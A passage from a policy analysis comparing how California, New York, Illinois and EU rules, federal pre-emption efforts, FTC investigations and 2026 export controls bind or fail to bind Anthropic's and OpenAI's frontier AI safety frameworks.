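All three state laws require a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need permission for the change, and the justification does not have to be convincing.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The pledge was in the company's voluntary policy, not its legal framework. Even if it had been in the legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to drop it as long as the company published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both straight away.

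A treaty's notice period delays a state's exit, but California's law lets a company change its framework first and disclose the change up to 30 days later. The company could therefore follow weaker rules for up to a month before anyone outside sees them.

The rule is also vague. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". The law does not require a company to list its changes either, so a company could publish a new version with a general justification and leave readers to find the weakened clauses. Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks suggests that companies would often do this.

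The EU code is stricter. Signatories must keep a log of how and why they changed their frameworks, and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted update within five business days. More importantly, the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the AI Act, so a company cannot escape it by editing its framework.

The code also comes closest to a legal version of the pause pledge. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes that judgement first, but the Act lets the Commission investigate it and, if necessary, order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator that power.

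New York almost went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final text does not include the ban.

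### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have one document for legal compliance and another for their voluntary commitments. The Midas Project argues that the legal compliance document is the weaker one. If so, the laws may be making only the less important promises binding.

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. The company identifies it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new document would apply the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

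| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous cyber abilities | "Critical" threshold | "Tier 3", with almost the same definition |
| Help for novices making biological weapons | "High" threshold | "Tier 2", with almost the same definition |
| What happens at a threshold | High: no deployment without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, with no separate rule for each tier |
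| Manipulation | Persuasion no longer tracked | Covered, but with no tiers yet |
| Competitors | May relax requirements under four conditions | No competitor clause |
| Explaining changes | No legal deadline | Log of material changes and reasons within 30 days |

The binding document restores a version of the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". Material changes also go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The absence of the competitor clause may mean little, however, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and could take its rivals' models into account.

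OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is less clear than its voluntary Preparedness Framework about limits on development. It implies that continued development, like deployment, depends on acceptable risk, but it states consequences only for deployment. The Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold led OpenAI to restrict its own work on Astra in August 2026, before release. This was the most visible constraint that any of OpenAI's promises placed on the company that year.

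The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is another example. Critics said OpenAI had wrongly left out misalignment safeguards, but the compliance document has no rule linking those safeguards to a cyber tier. If OpenAI released a similar model today, they would find it much harder to argue that the company had violated its legal framework.

OpenAI may have promised regulators more than it has told the public. The public document only summarizes its EU framework, so the full version could contain more detailed rules that the Commission could hold the company to. Californian officials can enforce only what OpenAI has published there.

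### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and Gallagher thinks other companies will now follow Anthropic's example and promise as little as the law allows.

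Anthropic gave an explanation similar to OpenAI's. It said the compliance framework would cover its legal duties, while the voluntary policy would reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

The charge was strongest when Anthropic published the document. Its voluntary policy then still included the pause pledge and set out the safeguards it would apply at each level, but Anthropic chose not to name that policy as its legal framework. The gap has been smaller since February 2026, but only because Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy. That policy still includes the Risk Reports and the promises to delay in certain competitive situations.

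The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy, including the cyber, radiological and nuclear risks that version 3.0 of that policy dropped. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes these, so Anthropic could not drop them from its compliance framework as easily. The law seems to have preserved the range of risks covered, but not the strength of the promises about them.

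The Midas Project is mostly right about Anthropic and partly right about OpenAI, though neither company need have acted in bad faith. Under all three state laws, a company can be fined for failing to follow an ambitious framework but not for writing a modest one, so a careful lawyer would advise any company to put only what it is certain to do in the binding document. The experiment with pledges that could never be lowered suggests that a ban on rewriting frameworks could lead companies to promise even less, unless the law also set a minimum.

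An audit would not fix a weak framework. Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework because the framework is so easy to follow. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards that companies have to meet. No equivalent body exists for AI.

SB 53 also partly covers voluntary documents, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even outside the framework the law requires. California could fine a company that falsely claimed to be applying a safeguard from its voluntary policy. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that openly drops a promise has not made a false statement.

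### The laws became weaker before they took effect

Legislators revised these laws under pressure too, mostly before companies had to obey them. Late amendments reduced SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An Assembly committee had earlier added a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not include it.

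New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The final act also omits the audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois lawmakers moved their bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028, the local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, though most duties other than frameworks and audits still begin in 2027.

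Illinois kept its audit requirement, so the states did not all move in the same direction. But a survival analysis that started when each law took effect would miss all of this weakening because it happened earlier, just as treaty statistics miss changes that weaken agreements before governments ratify them.

The remaining fines are small relative to revenue. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in spring 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The EU maximum also grows with the company, which avoids the weakness of a fixed penalty in the repeated game.

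California could bring a case over several violations, but it would take 600 violations to match the EU's maximum fine. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, because it might force the company to hand over internal documents and would attract attention from customers and investors.

### Attempts to override the states

The greatest threat to the state laws is probably federal pre-emption, in which Congress replaces or blocks state rules. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A Pentagon contract that required a company to drop a safeguard might therefore remove the company's state duty to keep it.

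Congress has struggled to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking support for new pre-emption language by November. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. The law firm Wilson Sonsini found that by July 2026 the federal government had not challenged the California or New York law, though the firm thought the audits might make Illinois a more likely target.

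Recent proposals would block some state AI laws and give companies some federal duties in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the ban began in 2027, Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, would probably not happen on time.

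A Senate draft is potentially much stronger. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators in September wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A company could not remove the duty or the government's blocking power by rewriting its framework. But Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that disagreements over how far the bill should go had already resurfaced that month. Congress does not appear to have passed either draft.

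Whether pre-emption would be a failure therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53 with the Senate's proposal, companies would have stronger duties. If it blocked the state laws and created only light disclosure rules, companies could have less to comply with than they do now. The White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations were closer to the second outcome. Gallagher notes that they called for overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

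The EU has also come under pressure to delay its rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the duties on frontier models, which were already in force. Even a date set in a statute can be moved, although the Commission needs the European Parliament and the member states to agree.

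### Using consumer protection law against broken promises

Companies can also face legal action over promises that no AI law requires them to make. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To establish deception, it generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

The FTC has often used this power to enforce privacy promises. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking several of them, and the company agreed to a settlement order lasting 20 years. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The order turned promises Facebook could have edited into duties it could not change alone, and the penalty for violating them was far larger than any in the state AI laws.

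The FTC has even limited a company's freedom to change a promise. In 2004, it acted against Gateway Learning, an education company, for changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to information that customers had already provided in reliance on the old ones.

A pause pledge is harder to enforce under consumer law. Few people buy a coding tool because its maker has promised to stop under certain conditions, so it would be difficult to show that the pledge influenced their decision. A company that announces it is dropping the pledge is no longer misleading new customers, and existing customers have usually not handed over anything comparable to private data. Consumer law is better suited to a company that falsely claims to be using a safeguard.

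In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

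An investigation does not mean either company broke the law. If it ends in a settlement like Facebook's, some voluntary safety promises could become binding for years without a new statute. Which promises became binding would depend on what the FTC thought a company had misled consumers about, and that might have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### The federal actions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation.

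Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

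These actions show that a government can stop a release without a new statute or treaty, and far faster than it could negotiate either. For 19 days, the export controls constrained Anthropic more than California's SB 53 had in over five months. They also removed the company's discretion, which neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's own framework did.

Legal duties of this kind can disappear as quickly as voluntary pledges. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it after less than 15 months. The reporting duty was binding, but it lasted slightly less time than the median for company promises that changed.

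The current arrangement is also harder to track than a company framework. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare versions of it to see what changed, as they can with Anthropic's policy.
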